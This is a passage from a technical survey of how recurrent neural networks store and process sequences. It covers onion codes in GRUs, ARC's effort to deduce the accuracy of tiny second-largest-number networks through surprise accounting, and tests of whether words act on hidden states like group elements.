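A good fit doesn't prove that the network uses all the information in the formula, because a scheme that counts from both ends can imitate one that counts only from the left. McCoy and colleagues also don't claim that the encoder actually multiplies item vectors by position vectors. And because the formula has no vector for a seventh position, it makes no prediction about lists of more than six items.

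### A list that moves through the state

An account by Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, starts from the update map instead of the finished state. It covers Elman networks that read a list and then, with zero input, repeat it over and over. The account divides the state space into as many linear subspaces, called variable memories, as the list has items. At every step, the update map moves the content of each memory to the one before it, and the content of the first goes round to the last. The readout always reads the last memory. With three items, this gives:

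| Step | Memory 1 | Memory 2 | Memory 3 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of reading | A | B | C |
| First output | B | C | A |
| Second output | C | A | B |
| Third output | A | B | C |

This gives a prediction about the weights that requires no fitting. In a list of $s$ items, every item returns to its original position after $s$ steps, so every eigenvalue of the shift satisfies $\lambda^s = 1$. The solutions are complex numbers, which rotate the state, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. For eight items they are 45 degrees apart, and each occurs as many times as there are numbers in an item.

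Karuvally and colleagues trained networks on lists of eight items, each made up of eight numbers that were 1 or −1, and compared the angles of the eigenvalues with the prediction. Networks with 128 units and no regularisation repeated the lists without error, and their angles differed from the prediction by only 0.0005 on average. But this was the only one of six settings for the repetition task that allowed the comparison, because in the other five the number of relevant eigenvalues did not match the prediction. Four of those five also had lower accuracy, from 50% to 93%. The fifth, with 64 units, reached 97%, although according to the account the task requires all 64 dimensions. The account did better on three related tasks, in which the network has to compute new outputs from the list.

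Any linear network that can repeat every possible list forever must have these eigenvalues, whichever coordinates it uses, so even a perfect match would not be specific to this mechanism. The match is mainly evidence that the trained network behaves almost linearly. Plots of the hidden state in the coordinates of the variable memories support the mechanism more directly, because they show the items moving from one memory to the next. Swapping the contents of two memories and checking the output would be a stronger test.

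The account failed for a network that had to repeat 16 items of five numbers each. Storing them should take 80 dimensions, but only 63 eigenvalues were near the unit circle, and the plots no longer showed the items. Karuvally and colleagues conclude that the network had compressed the list with a nonlinear code. They observed such codes when a network had few spare dimensions or when regularisation was strong.

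### Storing position as magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe one such code in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. In what they call an onion code, an item has the same direction in every position, and only its magnitude encodes its position.

Their toy model multiplies the first item by 1, the second by 0.4, the third by 0.16 and so on. Let *a* be (1, 0) and *b* be (0, 1). The list *baa* then has the state

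$$(0, 1) + 0.4\,(1, 0) + 0.16\,(1, 0) = (0.56,\ 1)$$

The decoder writes the item with the largest value, here *b*, and receives its own output as the next input. It can then subtract *b* at full size, which leaves (0.56, 0). Now *a* is largest, so the decoder writes *a*. Subtracting 0.4 leaves (0.16, 0), and the decoder writes *a* again.

The factor must be below 0.5. With 0.4, all later items add up to less than 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 0.67, so they can never outweigh the first.

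A linear probe can't read the second item from this code. Here are the values of unit 1 for all lists of three (unit 2 is always 1.56 minus unit 1):

| Second item | Values of unit 1 |
|---|---|
| *a* | 0.40, 0.56, 1.40, 1.56 |
| *b* | 0, 0.16, 1.00, 1.16 |

The two rows alternate, so no single threshold separates them. The first item is easy to read from unit 1, which is at least 1 if the item is *a* and at most 0.56 if it is *b*.

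Csordás and colleagues arrived at this code after two other hypotheses had failed. They trained GRUs to repeat lists of up to nine tokens from a vocabulary of 30. The smallest GRUs, with 48 units, got 95% of the lists right, and those with 128 or more got nearly all of them right.

Their first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace. They learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. Then they ran the GRU on two lists and copied the coordinates for some positions from one state to the other. If the hypothesis is right, combining positions 1 and 3 of "b 4 a 1" with positions 2 and 4 of "X d Y c" should make the GRU output "b d a c". The second hypothesis was that each subspace stores a pair of neighbouring tokens.

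Both failed for the smallest GRUs. The update gates suggested the third hypothesis. In a GRU with 1,024 units, different units closed their gates sharply at different positions, each keeping what it had stored by then. In one with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. To test the onion code, Csordás and colleagues replaced the token at position $j$ by changing the state to

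$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{new} - e_{old})$$

The token vectors $e$ are learned, and the scale $s_j$ follows a learned curve with an exponential and a linear part. The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended list, in percent.

| Units | Separate positions | Pairs of tokens | Onion code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
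| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The onion intervention reached only 21% when it used a fixed rule for the scale instead of a learned curve. Comparing it with the test for separate positions is uneven, because that test replaces about half of the tokens at once and the onion test replaces one. But the test for pairs also replaces one token at a time, and it failed in the small GRUs too.

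The onion intervention works in the large GRUs as well, although they keep positions in separate subspaces. The intervention gives each unit its own scale, so it can imitate units that close one after another. Its success alone therefore doesn't show that a network uses an onion code.

Probes provide better evidence. For GRUs with 64 units, a linear probe was 1% accurate and a probe with a hidden layer was 4% accurate. A newly trained GRU decoder reached 98% when it received its own outputs and 25% when it didn't. A probe that removes one layer of the representation at a time reached 97%.

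Lack of space is only part of the explanation. As in the earlier experiments with different decoders, the way the network writes its output influences how it stores the list. Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while writing, which makes peeling impossible. With 64 units, these GRUs still solved the task, a linear probe read their lists with 89% accuracy, and the onion intervention worked only 41% of the time.

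### Whether features are directions

Much current interpretability work assumes that networks store features as directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Csordás and colleagues offer the onion code as a counterexample to the strong version of this hypothesis, the claim that all features are stored this way. In an onion code, "*a* in second position" and "*a* in third position" share one direction, so no subspace contains one without the other.

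The small GRUs contradict the hypothesis if it requires that a linear probe can read each feature, or that each feature has its own subspace. But the state in the toy model is still a sum with one vector for each item in its position, and replacing an item still means adding a fixed vector. The state is also a tensor product code in which the position vector is a single number. The recovery step fails because single numbers are always multiples of one another, so a network that stores a list by addition may still need a nonlinear procedure to read it.

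Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, make a similar point. They fitted the tensor product formula to Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 256 units that copied or reversed lists of six tokens. With the formula in place of the encoder, the decoders wrote at least 99.9% of the lists correctly. Linear probes were much less reliable for some networks. These are their accuracies, in percent, for the networks that reversed the list:

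| Position in the input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elman | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GRU | 58.7 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 |
| LSTM | 65.9 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 87.1 | 98.9 | 100 |

A reversing network writes the last token first, so the probes do worst on the tokens that the decoder needs last. An onion code would produce this pattern, because those tokens would be in the innermost layers. Zhang and McCoy did not test for layers, so the resemblance is only suggestive. They also calculated a second set of probes from the fitted formula, using the recovery step and no labelled states. In the GRU, these probes scored lowest at the same positions, with 57.3% at the first and 76.7% at the second. The formula therefore predicted roughly where linear probes would do worst.

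The counterexample comes from small networks and an artificial task. An onion code suits a list that the network has to output in order or in reverse, but it gives no direct access to an item in the middle. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models could also develop such codes, because these models have to fit very many features into comparatively few dimensions. The researchers did not test this.

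## Finding the second-largest number: how completely a tiny network can be explained

None of the explanations so far lets us deduce how accurate a network is. Csordás and colleagues could edit the lists that their GRUs had stored, but they had to run the GRUs to find out how many lists the networks repeated correctly. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC wants an explanation of one of these networks to be complete enough that we can deduce the network's accuracy from it.

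ARC has spent the longest on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. For the list 3, 9, 5, the right answer is the third position. The task isn't linguistic, but it suits a strict test because the inputs have an exact definition: each number comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The networks are Elman networks with ReLU and no bias:

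$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + U x_t), \qquad s = V h_n$$

Here $x_t$ is a single number. After the last of the $n$ numbers, the readout gives one score for each position, and the highest score is the network's answer. ARC analysed three of these networks:

| Units | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less understood |
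| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | not understood |

### Two yardsticks for an explanation

ARC equates an explanation of a network's performance with a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate deduced from the network's weights. Running the network on 1,000 random lists and counting the right answers is not mechanistic, because it requires assuming that the network performs similarly on other lists. For lists of ten numbers, even an estimate of 10% is mechanistic, since there are ten positions to choose from, but it is a very poor one.

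One way to judge an estimate is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If the true accuracy is $p$, sampling $N$ lists has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/N$. For the 432-parameter network and 1,000 lists, the typical error is 0.67 percentage points. Those 1,000 runs take fewer than three million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second, so sampling is hard to beat. Because a method could come close on one network by luck, ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered networks.

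The other yardstick, surprise accounting, measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduced it in 2024 with this formula:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

Both terms are in bits. An event with probability $P$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/P)$, so a fair coin landing heads contributes 1 bit. The first term counts the checks in the explanation that came out right by chance, and the second counts what remains unexplained.

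ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output could equally have been FALSE, so 256 bits are unexplained. It takes 1 bit to specify that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so about 106 bits remain unexplained, for a total of 107. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other half. An explanation that checks this gate by gate takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained, because "A or not A" is always true.

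ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For example, training that finds weights as good as the best of a million random settings has applied about 20 bits of optimisation.

A proof would be stricter than either yardstick, and researchers have proved lower bounds on accuracy for some small networks, including ones that multiply group elements. But a proof must allow for the worst possible interaction between any two parts of a network, even where the interaction is incidental. ARC expects this to make proofs unworkable for large networks. Researchers making a mechanistic estimate can assume that parts don't interact until someone points out that they do, so the estimate can be wrong, and new findings can overturn it.

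### Ten parameters in full

The analysis of the smallest network also shows how to build a perfect one by hand:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. For the input (3, 1):

- After 3, the state is ReLU(3, −3) = (3, 0).
- For 1, the product $W h_1$ is (−3, 3). Adding (1, −1) gives (−2, 2), and ReLU turns this into (0, 2).
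- The scores are (−2, 2), so the network chooses the second position, which holds the 1.

For (1, 3), the state is (1, 0) after the first number. Then (−1, 1) plus (3, −3) gives (2, −2), which ReLU turns into (2, 0). The scores are (2, −2), so the network correctly outputs the first position. For any input, the difference between the two numbers ends up in unit 1 if the second is larger and in unit 2 if the first is larger, and the other unit is zero.

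The trained network has the same signs but less tidy sizes. Multiplying a unit by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant changes no output, so ARC first rescaled the units to make the input weights 1 and −1. The other matrix is then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}-a&b\\c&-d\end{pmatrix}$$

where $a$ and $d$ are between 0 and 1, and $b$ and $c$ are at least 1. The readout weights have the same signs as in the hand-built network. The second score minus the first is therefore $\Delta = q\,h_{(2)} - p\,h_{(1)}$, where $h_{(1)}$ and $h_{(2)}$ are the final values of the two units and $p$ and $q$ are positive. The network is right if $\Delta$ is positive when $x_1 > x_2$ and negative when $x_1 < x_2$.

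Suppose $x_1$ is positive. The state after the first number is $(x_1, 0)$, and the final values are

$$h_{(1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - a x_1), \qquad h_{(2)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(c x_1 - x_2)$$

This leaves three cases:

- If $x_2$ is below $a x_1$, only unit 2 is on and $\Delta$ is positive. This is right, because $a$ is at most 1 and so $x_2$ is smaller than $x_1$.
- If $x_2$ is above $c x_1$, only unit 1 is on and $\Delta$ is negative. This is also right, because $c$ is at least 1.
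- In between, both units are on and $\Delta = (pa + qc)\,x_1 - (p + q)\,x_2$.

In the third case the network is always right only if the two coefficients are equal. A negative $x_1$ gives three similar cases with $b$ and $d$, so the input plane has six regions. Errors can occur in only two of them. ARC found that the coefficients in these two regions are equal to within about one part in 2,048 ($2^{11}$). If the coefficient of $x_1$ is larger by this amount, the network gets (1, 1.0002) wrong, because when $x_1 = 1$ it switches its answer at $x_2 = 1.0005$ instead of $x_2 = 1$.

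The error rate follows from geometry. The network switches its answer along a line of slope $1 + 2^{-11}$, while the correct line has slope 1. Near slope 1, a small change in slope turns a line by half that amount in radians, so the two lines are $2^{-12}$ apart. There is one such wedge for positive $x_1$ and one for negative $x_1$, which makes $2^{-11}$ in total. All directions in the plane are equally likely for these inputs, and a full circle is $2\pi$, so

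$$\text{error rate} \approx \frac{2^{-11}}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

The measured error rate is very close to this estimate, which takes a handful of operations to compute. Measuring the rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of lists, because a sample of 13,000 would contain no errors about 37% of the time.

In its surprise accounting, ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four entries of $W$ has absolute value above or below 1. It adds 4 bits for comparing the coefficients in the four regions where one unit is on, and 22 bits for finding them equal to within one part in $2^{11}$ in the other two regions. The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left to explain. The 4 bits seem unnecessary, because the right answer in those four regions already follows from the signs and sizes, so 36 bits would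 be enough.

ARC writes that 40 bits "plausibly" matches the amount of optimisation that selected the network, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC did not measure that amount, so the conclusion that the network is fully understood is partly a judgement. The prediction of the error rate doesn't depend on this judgement.

### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list. The surprise grows with the number of regions, but the optimisation can't exceed the size of the weights, which is 13,824 bits (432 weights of 32 bits each).

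For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries in the weights. Its two estimates, which use different amounts of computation, roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that this network meets the standard of full understanding, but the analysis led to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

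In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for units with a recognisable job. After rescaling, units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other units, and their weights are close to these rules:

$$h_{(2)} \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(h_{(2)} + h_{(4)}\big), \qquad h_{(4)} \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x - h_{(2)} - h_{(4)}\big)$$

Together they hold the running maximum, the largest number so far (or zero, if every number was negative). Unit 2 stores the maximum before the latest number, and unit 4 stores the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Three more units build on these two:

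$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{(6)} &\leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(h_{(2)} - x\big)\\
h_{(7)} &\leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(h_{(2)} + h_{(4)} - x\big)\\
h_{(1)} &\leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(h_{(2)} + h_{(4)} + h_{(6)} - h_{(7)} - x\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Following these rules for the list 2, 5, 3, 1 gives:

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
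| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Unit 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Units 6 and 1 hold leave-one-out maxima, also minus the latest number. Unit 6 leaves out the number one step back, and unit 1 leaves out the number two steps back. In the last row, unit 1 leaves out the 5, so its value plus the latest number is 2 + 1 = 3, the second-largest number in the list. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, so these units help to show where the largest number was and what the second-largest is.

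ARC extended the pattern to a hand-built network whose 22 units form all ten leave-one-out maxima. That network is 99% accurate, but building it did not produce an estimate of the trained network's accuracy, for three reasons. Most of the other 11 units in the trained network have dense connections and no obvious function. ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. Finally, the rules above are approximations whose errors grow as one unit builds on another, and estimating accuracy requires working out how often those errors change the answer.

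### Attempts by readers

ARC published the network with a challenge to estimate its accuracy mechanistically, and to do so as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Two readers posted analyses on the forum where the study appeared.

One of them studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found a simple formula for the input that each receives from the old state:

$$\text{input} \approx a(\delta)\,M + b(\delta)\,\max(S, 0)$$

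$M$ is the largest number so far, $S$ is the second-largest, and $\delta$ is the number of steps since the largest appeared. With separate coefficients for each unit and each value of $\delta$, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation (an R-squared of 0.992), though for some subsets of the data the figure was closer to 95%. The reader agreed that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. It only partly explained how the weights produce the pattern, and did not cover how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number. Jacob Hilton, who wrote up the study for ARC, called the explanation a "good start".

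The other reader, Martin Keane, found that ablating almost any unit sharply lowers accuracy. Keane also worked out which units are on at each step for different positions of the two largest numbers. When this pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and a single matrix can describe several steps at once. Hilton thought Keane was getting close, but asked for an estimate of the accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights rather than observed.

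A good fit to the units' values is weak evidence of accuracy, because a small deviation can decide the answer when two scores are nearly tied. Keane also found that the network was right every time when all but the two largest numbers were set to zero. The 4.7% of errors must therefore depend on the other eight numbers, and an analysis of the two largest alone would predict perfect accuracy.

Nobody appears to have met the challenge by early December 2026. About six months after the study appeared, Hilton described progress on these networks as "fairly marginal". ARC has turned to networks with random weights, which it hopes to understand first and then follow through training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for random feedforward networks, which have no recurrence. The method estimates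 a network's expected output by calculating how the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the units change from layer to layer. With 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, it was roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling.

This does not carry over to the 432-parameter network, which has only 16 units, applies the same matrix at every step and has trained weights. Wu and colleagues list narrow networks, very deep networks, non-independent weights and trained weights as open problems. ARC also ran a public contest on random networks in 2026, and explained that good estimates for trained networks are hard "even for tiny models".

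### Is the standard too strict?

The 432-parameter network shows why an explanation should have to produce a number, as the standard requires. The account of leave-one-out maxima is convincing, and it was good enough to build a working network. But that network is 99% accurate and the trained one is 95.3% accurate, so we can't tell how well training has carried out a solution just by knowing the idea behind it.

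Estimates of this kind could also help researchers find failures that are too rare to detect by sampling. Wu and colleagues used their method to estimate the probability that an output of a random network exceeds a threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, their relative error was below 30% even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, for which that many samples would almost always have given an estimate of zero. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director since 2026, argues in *Returning to ARC* that knowing why a model does well in training would let researchers predict when its accuracy will deteriorate on different inputs.

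However, useful but incomplete explanations get no credit under this standard. Lakretz and colleagues correctly predicted which verb in a nested sentence an LSTM would get wrong, although they could not deduce its error rate. By Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding, that prediction counts as a partial success.

ARC accepts that an estimate can also meet the standard without helping anyone understand the network. *ARC progress update* contrasts ARC's goal of "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most other researchers seek, and ARC doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach.

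Applying the standard to language models raises a further problem, because no formula defines the distribution of real text. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, proposes learning about the text from samples and using deduction only for the model. ARC has spent very little time on this, according to the account. Language models also memorise facts that nobody could deduce. For these, ARC would accept a lookup table as an explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

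Even advocates of such explanations are unsure whether researchers can find them. Christiano thinks they very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

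## Do words act on a hidden state like elements of a group?

Most of the explanations so far describe what a hidden state contains. Another approach is to describe what each word does to the state. For a word $w$ with the vector $x_w$, the update map becomes a function of the state alone:

$$R_w h = F(h, x_w)$$

When a network reads "not good", $R_{\text{not}}$ acts first and $R_{\text{good}}$ second, which gives $R_{\text{good}}R_{\text{not}}h$. If these maps followed simple algebraic laws, researchers could work out the effect of a long text on any starting state from the effects of its words.

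### Groups and rotations

A group is a set of operations, with a way of combining them, that meets four conditions:

- Closure: combining two operations gives another operation in the set.
- Associativity: $(ab)c = a(bc)$.
- Identity: one operation changes nothing.
- Inverses: for every operation, another one undoes it.

The rotations of a plane around a point form a group. A rotation by the angle $\theta$ has the matrix

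$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}$$

Rotating by 30 degrees and then by 45 is the same as rotating by 75. A rotation by 0 degrees is the identity, and a rotation by $-\theta$ undoes one by $\theta$. Because the angle can vary smoothly, these rotations form a Lie group. Plane rotations commute, meaning their order doesn't matter. Rotations in three or more dimensions usually don't, so a group can also reflect word order.

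Associativity always holds for words, because they are maps applied one after another. The other conditions can fail. In the two-letter network from the first section, the letter *b* has no inverse. The state is (0.5, 1.5) after *ab* and (0, 2) after *abb*. Another *b* takes both states to (0, 2), because ReLU replaces the negative value of unit 1 with zero. No later letter can restore both states, because it starts from (0, 2) either way.

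### Searching for an identity, inverses and products

Cantrell (2018), in *The emergent algebraic structure of RNNs and embeddings in NLP*, looked for a group in GRUs that assign tweets to one of ten accounts. There were some reasons to expect one. The network has to ignore the tokens that pad short tweets, so there should be an identity element. Contractions suggest that one word can have the same effect as two, and people's ability to take back what they have said suggests inverses.

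Cantrell trained the GRUs and their word vectors together on 22,106 tweets. The number of coordinates in a word vector, $m$, and the number of units, $n$, each ranged from 20 to 280. Accuracy ranged from 50.1% to 89.7%. With the weights frozen, Cantrell used gradient descent to search for a vector $x$ that brings a result $y$ as close as possible to a target $T$. The relative error is the length of $y - T$ divided by the length of $T$, where $y$ and $T$ depend on the condition:

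| Condition | Result $y$ | Target $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | $R_x h$ | $h$ |
| Inverse of $w$ | $R_x R_w h$ | $h$ |
| Product of $u$ and $v$ | $R_x h$ | $R_v R_u h$ |
| Commutator of $u$ and $v$ | $R_x h$ | $C = R_v R_u h - R_u R_v h$ |

For the commutator, the denominator is never below $10^{-6}$.

The vector $x$ doesn't have to belong to an actual word. Cantrell counted a condition as satisfied if the average error was below 1%.

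| Test | States | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | several | below 1% for almost all sizes |
| Inverse of one word | random | below 1% if $m$ is large enough relative to $n$ |
| Product of two words from the same tweet | random | below 1% if $m$ is large enough relative to $n$ |
| Product of all the words in a tweet | initial state only | below 1% if $m$ is large enough relative to $n$ |
| Inverse of all the words in a tweet | initial state only | below 1% if $m$ is large enough relative to $n$ |
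| Product of any two words | random | 7.51% at best |
| Commutator of any two words | random | 80% or more |

Some pairs of words nearly commute, which makes the denominator of the commutator error tiny and could have explained why the error was high. Cantrell removed such pairs in a further search, but the error was still at least 80%. This failure is not evidence against a group, because plane rotations form a group even though their $C$ is always zero and no rotation takes every state to zero. Cantrell included the test to check for other structures, such as a Lie algebra.

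Cantrell concluded that words "naturally embed" as elements of a Lie group, and that the GRU provides a nonlinear version of a group representation.

### Equations and unknowns

Much of the table has a simpler explanation. For one state and one target, the condition $R_x h = \text{target}$ is a set of $n$ equations, one for each unit, in $m$ unknowns, the coordinates of $x$. If $m$ is at least $n$, a solution will often exist whether or not the words form a group.

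In the two-letter network, the vector (0.5, −0.5) leaves the state (1, 0) unchanged, as an identity would, but sends the state (0, 1) to (0, 0). For (1, 0), $W h$ is (0.5, 0.5), and adding the vector gives (1, 0) again. For (0, 1), $W h$ is (−0.5, 0.5), and adding the same vector gives (0, 0).

For words to act like elements of a group, the same vector must work for every state, and each additional state adds $n$ equations but no unknowns. Cantrell's two tests on whole tweets used only the initial state, so they can't show that one vector reproduces or undoes a tweet's effect on every state. Cantrell doesn't specify whether the tests on random states required one vector to work for all of them or searched for a separate vector for each. The errors for single-word inverses and for pairs from the same tweet depended on $m$ and $n$ in almost the same way as the errors for whole tweets, which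 suggests that the number of unknowns mattered in those tests too.

Counting equations doesn't fully explain the results, because if each search involved only one state, arbitrary pairs should have done about as well as pairs from the same tweet. It would help to run the searches on an untrained GRU and to try the vectors they find on new states.

The identity is the most convincing result, since a GRU can have an identity that works for all states. A GRU keeps its state when all its update gates are near 0. The units' values lie between −1 and 1, which limits their influence on the gates, so a long enough input vector in the right direction will close every gate regardless of the state. With random weights, such a direction exists if $m$ is at least $n$ and becomes unlikely once $n$ is well above $2m$. This fits the possible exceptions Cantrell noticed at small $m$ and large $n$. The identity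 therefore follows largely from the design of the GRU, and training the network to ignore padding makes it even easier to find.

Cantrell acknowledges not having checked whether the identity, inverses and products are unique, as a group requires. With more unknowns than equations, a search on one state would typically have many solutions, which might give different results on other states.

Cantrell also tried multiplying the GRU's output by an $n \times p$ matrix, trained along with $x$, and comparing only the $p$ resulting numbers. In a network with $m = 280$ and $n = 220$, all the conditions that had succeeded for large $m$ held at every $p$. But comparing fewer numbers leaves fewer equations to satisfy, and the matrix can discard whatever differs between states. For example, (0.5, 0.9) and (−0.5, 0.9) become identical if the matrix keeps only the second unit.

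In that network, three of the four errors were lowest at $p$ around 100, and Cantrell took the shared minimum as a sign of a common structure. In a retrained network of the same size, the minimum was at a much lower $p$. Group representations consist of irreducible representations, which come in fixed sizes, so a stable $p$ would have been better evidence.

### Failed products and parallel transport

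Cantrell offers two explanations for the failure of arbitrary products. The first is that the words belong to a product of several Lie groups, with no multiplication defined between them. This doesn't work as stated, because elements of a product of groups combine component by component, and the result is always in the product. The GRU can also process any two words in succession, so their combined effect always exists. The second explanation is that all words belong to one larger group, but the GRU handles pairs badly if they did not occur together in training. If so, training on more combinations of words should reduce the error, but Cantrell did not test this.

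Cantrell also connects the GRU to parallel transport, a way of carrying an arrow along a path on a curved surface without turning it more than the surface requires. If we carry an arrow from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator and back to the pole, it ends up at 90 degrees to its original direction. In Cantrell's reading, the sentence is the path and the hidden state is the arrow. The argument starts by rewriting the update as

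$$(h_{t+1} - h_t) + \gamma_{w_t} h_t = 0, \qquad \gamma_w = 1 - R_w$$

which resembles the equation for parallel transport. But this form is available for any update map whatsoever, so the resemblance isn't evidence about trained GRUs. An arrow also shouldn't turn while the path stands still. If the path runs directly through the word vectors, a repeated word should leave the state unchanged, yet a second "very" can change a GRU's state. Cantrell allows the path to run through some other space connected to the words, without identifying one.

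Neither the group nor parallel transport led to a prediction about the GRU's behaviour on new tweets. But the group would imply that if a word has a true inverse, inserting the word and then its inverse anywhere in a tweet should leave the classification unchanged.

### One matrix for each character

The combined effect of two words is always a function of the hidden state, but that function can be hard to describe. Bernardy and Lappin point out in *Unitary Recurrent Networks* that for an LSTM, the combined functions have no simpler description than functions in general. If every word acts as a matrix instead, the effect of any text is the product of its words' matrices, which is another matrix of the same size.

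Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, built a language model on this principle. It is a linear recurrence in which each character $x$ has its own matrix $W_x$ and vector $b_x$:

$$h_t = W_{x_t}h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}$$

Two characters in a row have the combined effect

$$h \mapsto W_2W_1h + W_2b_1 + b_2$$

This again consists of one matrix and one vector. A researcher can compute them in advance for any string, and then apply the string at the cost of a single character. As in any linear recurrence, each earlier character adds its own term. The character at position $j$ contributes exactly

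$$V\,W_{x_t}W_{x_{t-1}}\cdots W_{x_{j+1}}\,b_{x_j}$$

to the scores after position $t$, whatever came before it. Contextual decomposition of an LSTM gives only an approximation of such contributions.

For example, after "annual reve", the network predicts an *n*, as in "revenue". The contributions of "reve" alone would favour an *r*, as in "reverse", but those of "annual" change the prediction to *n*. On average, a character's contribution shrinks quickly over the next ten characters or so and more slowly after that. When the network is limited to the most recent characters, its predictions improve rapidly as that history grows to about ten characters, then hardly at all.

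The 27 matrices in this model contain about 1.26 million numbers, so exact contributions do not yet provide a simple explanation. Foerster and colleagues came closer to one with a network of 35 units that tracks the nesting depth, from 0 to 5, of two types of bracket. In suitable coordinates, the network's state contains one marker for the depth of each type. An opening bracket moves the marker for its type up one place, a closing bracket moves it down one, and the other marker stays where it is. Only 24 of the 35 dimensions have any noticeable effect.

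Even here the characters don't form a group. The marker can't go above depth 5, so an opening bracket takes both depth 4 and depth 5 to depth 5, and no later character can separate them again. The maps form a monoid, which doesn't need inverses.

How much accuracy the design costs depends on the task. The table gives the average penalty in bits (base-2 logarithms), and lower is better.

| Text | Parameters | Switched network | LSTM |
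|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, by character | up to 80,000 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Wikipedia, by character | up to 1.28 million | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Wikipedia, by pair of characters | 1.3 million | 3.55 | 3.4 |
| Billion Word Benchmark, by byte | 41 and 44 million | 1.36 | 1.1 |

A similar network with the same matrix for every character reached only 3.1 bits on Wikipedia, so the separate matrices are essential. They also account for most of the network's parameters. If the network reads pairs of characters, it needs 729 matrices, and each has to be much smaller to keep the total number of parameters the same. With 216 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the matrices and vectors would contain 2.3 billion parameters.

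### Words as rotations

A unitary recurrent network makes the words elements of a Lie group by design. In the version of Bernardy and Lappin (2022), in *A Neural Model for Compositional Word Embeddings and Sentence Processing*, the update is $h_t = Q_w h_{t-1}$, where $Q_w$ is an orthogonal matrix, which means that $Q_w^\top Q_w = I$. Its inverse is therefore its transpose. To keep the matrices orthogonal during training, the network learns a matrix $S_w$ with $S_w^\top = -S_w$ and computes $Q_w = e^{S_w}$. In two dimensions,

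$$S = \begin{pmatrix}0&-\theta\\ \theta&0\end{pmatrix}$$

gives the rotation by $\theta$. In a larger space, $Q_w$ rotates several planes at once, each by its own angle.

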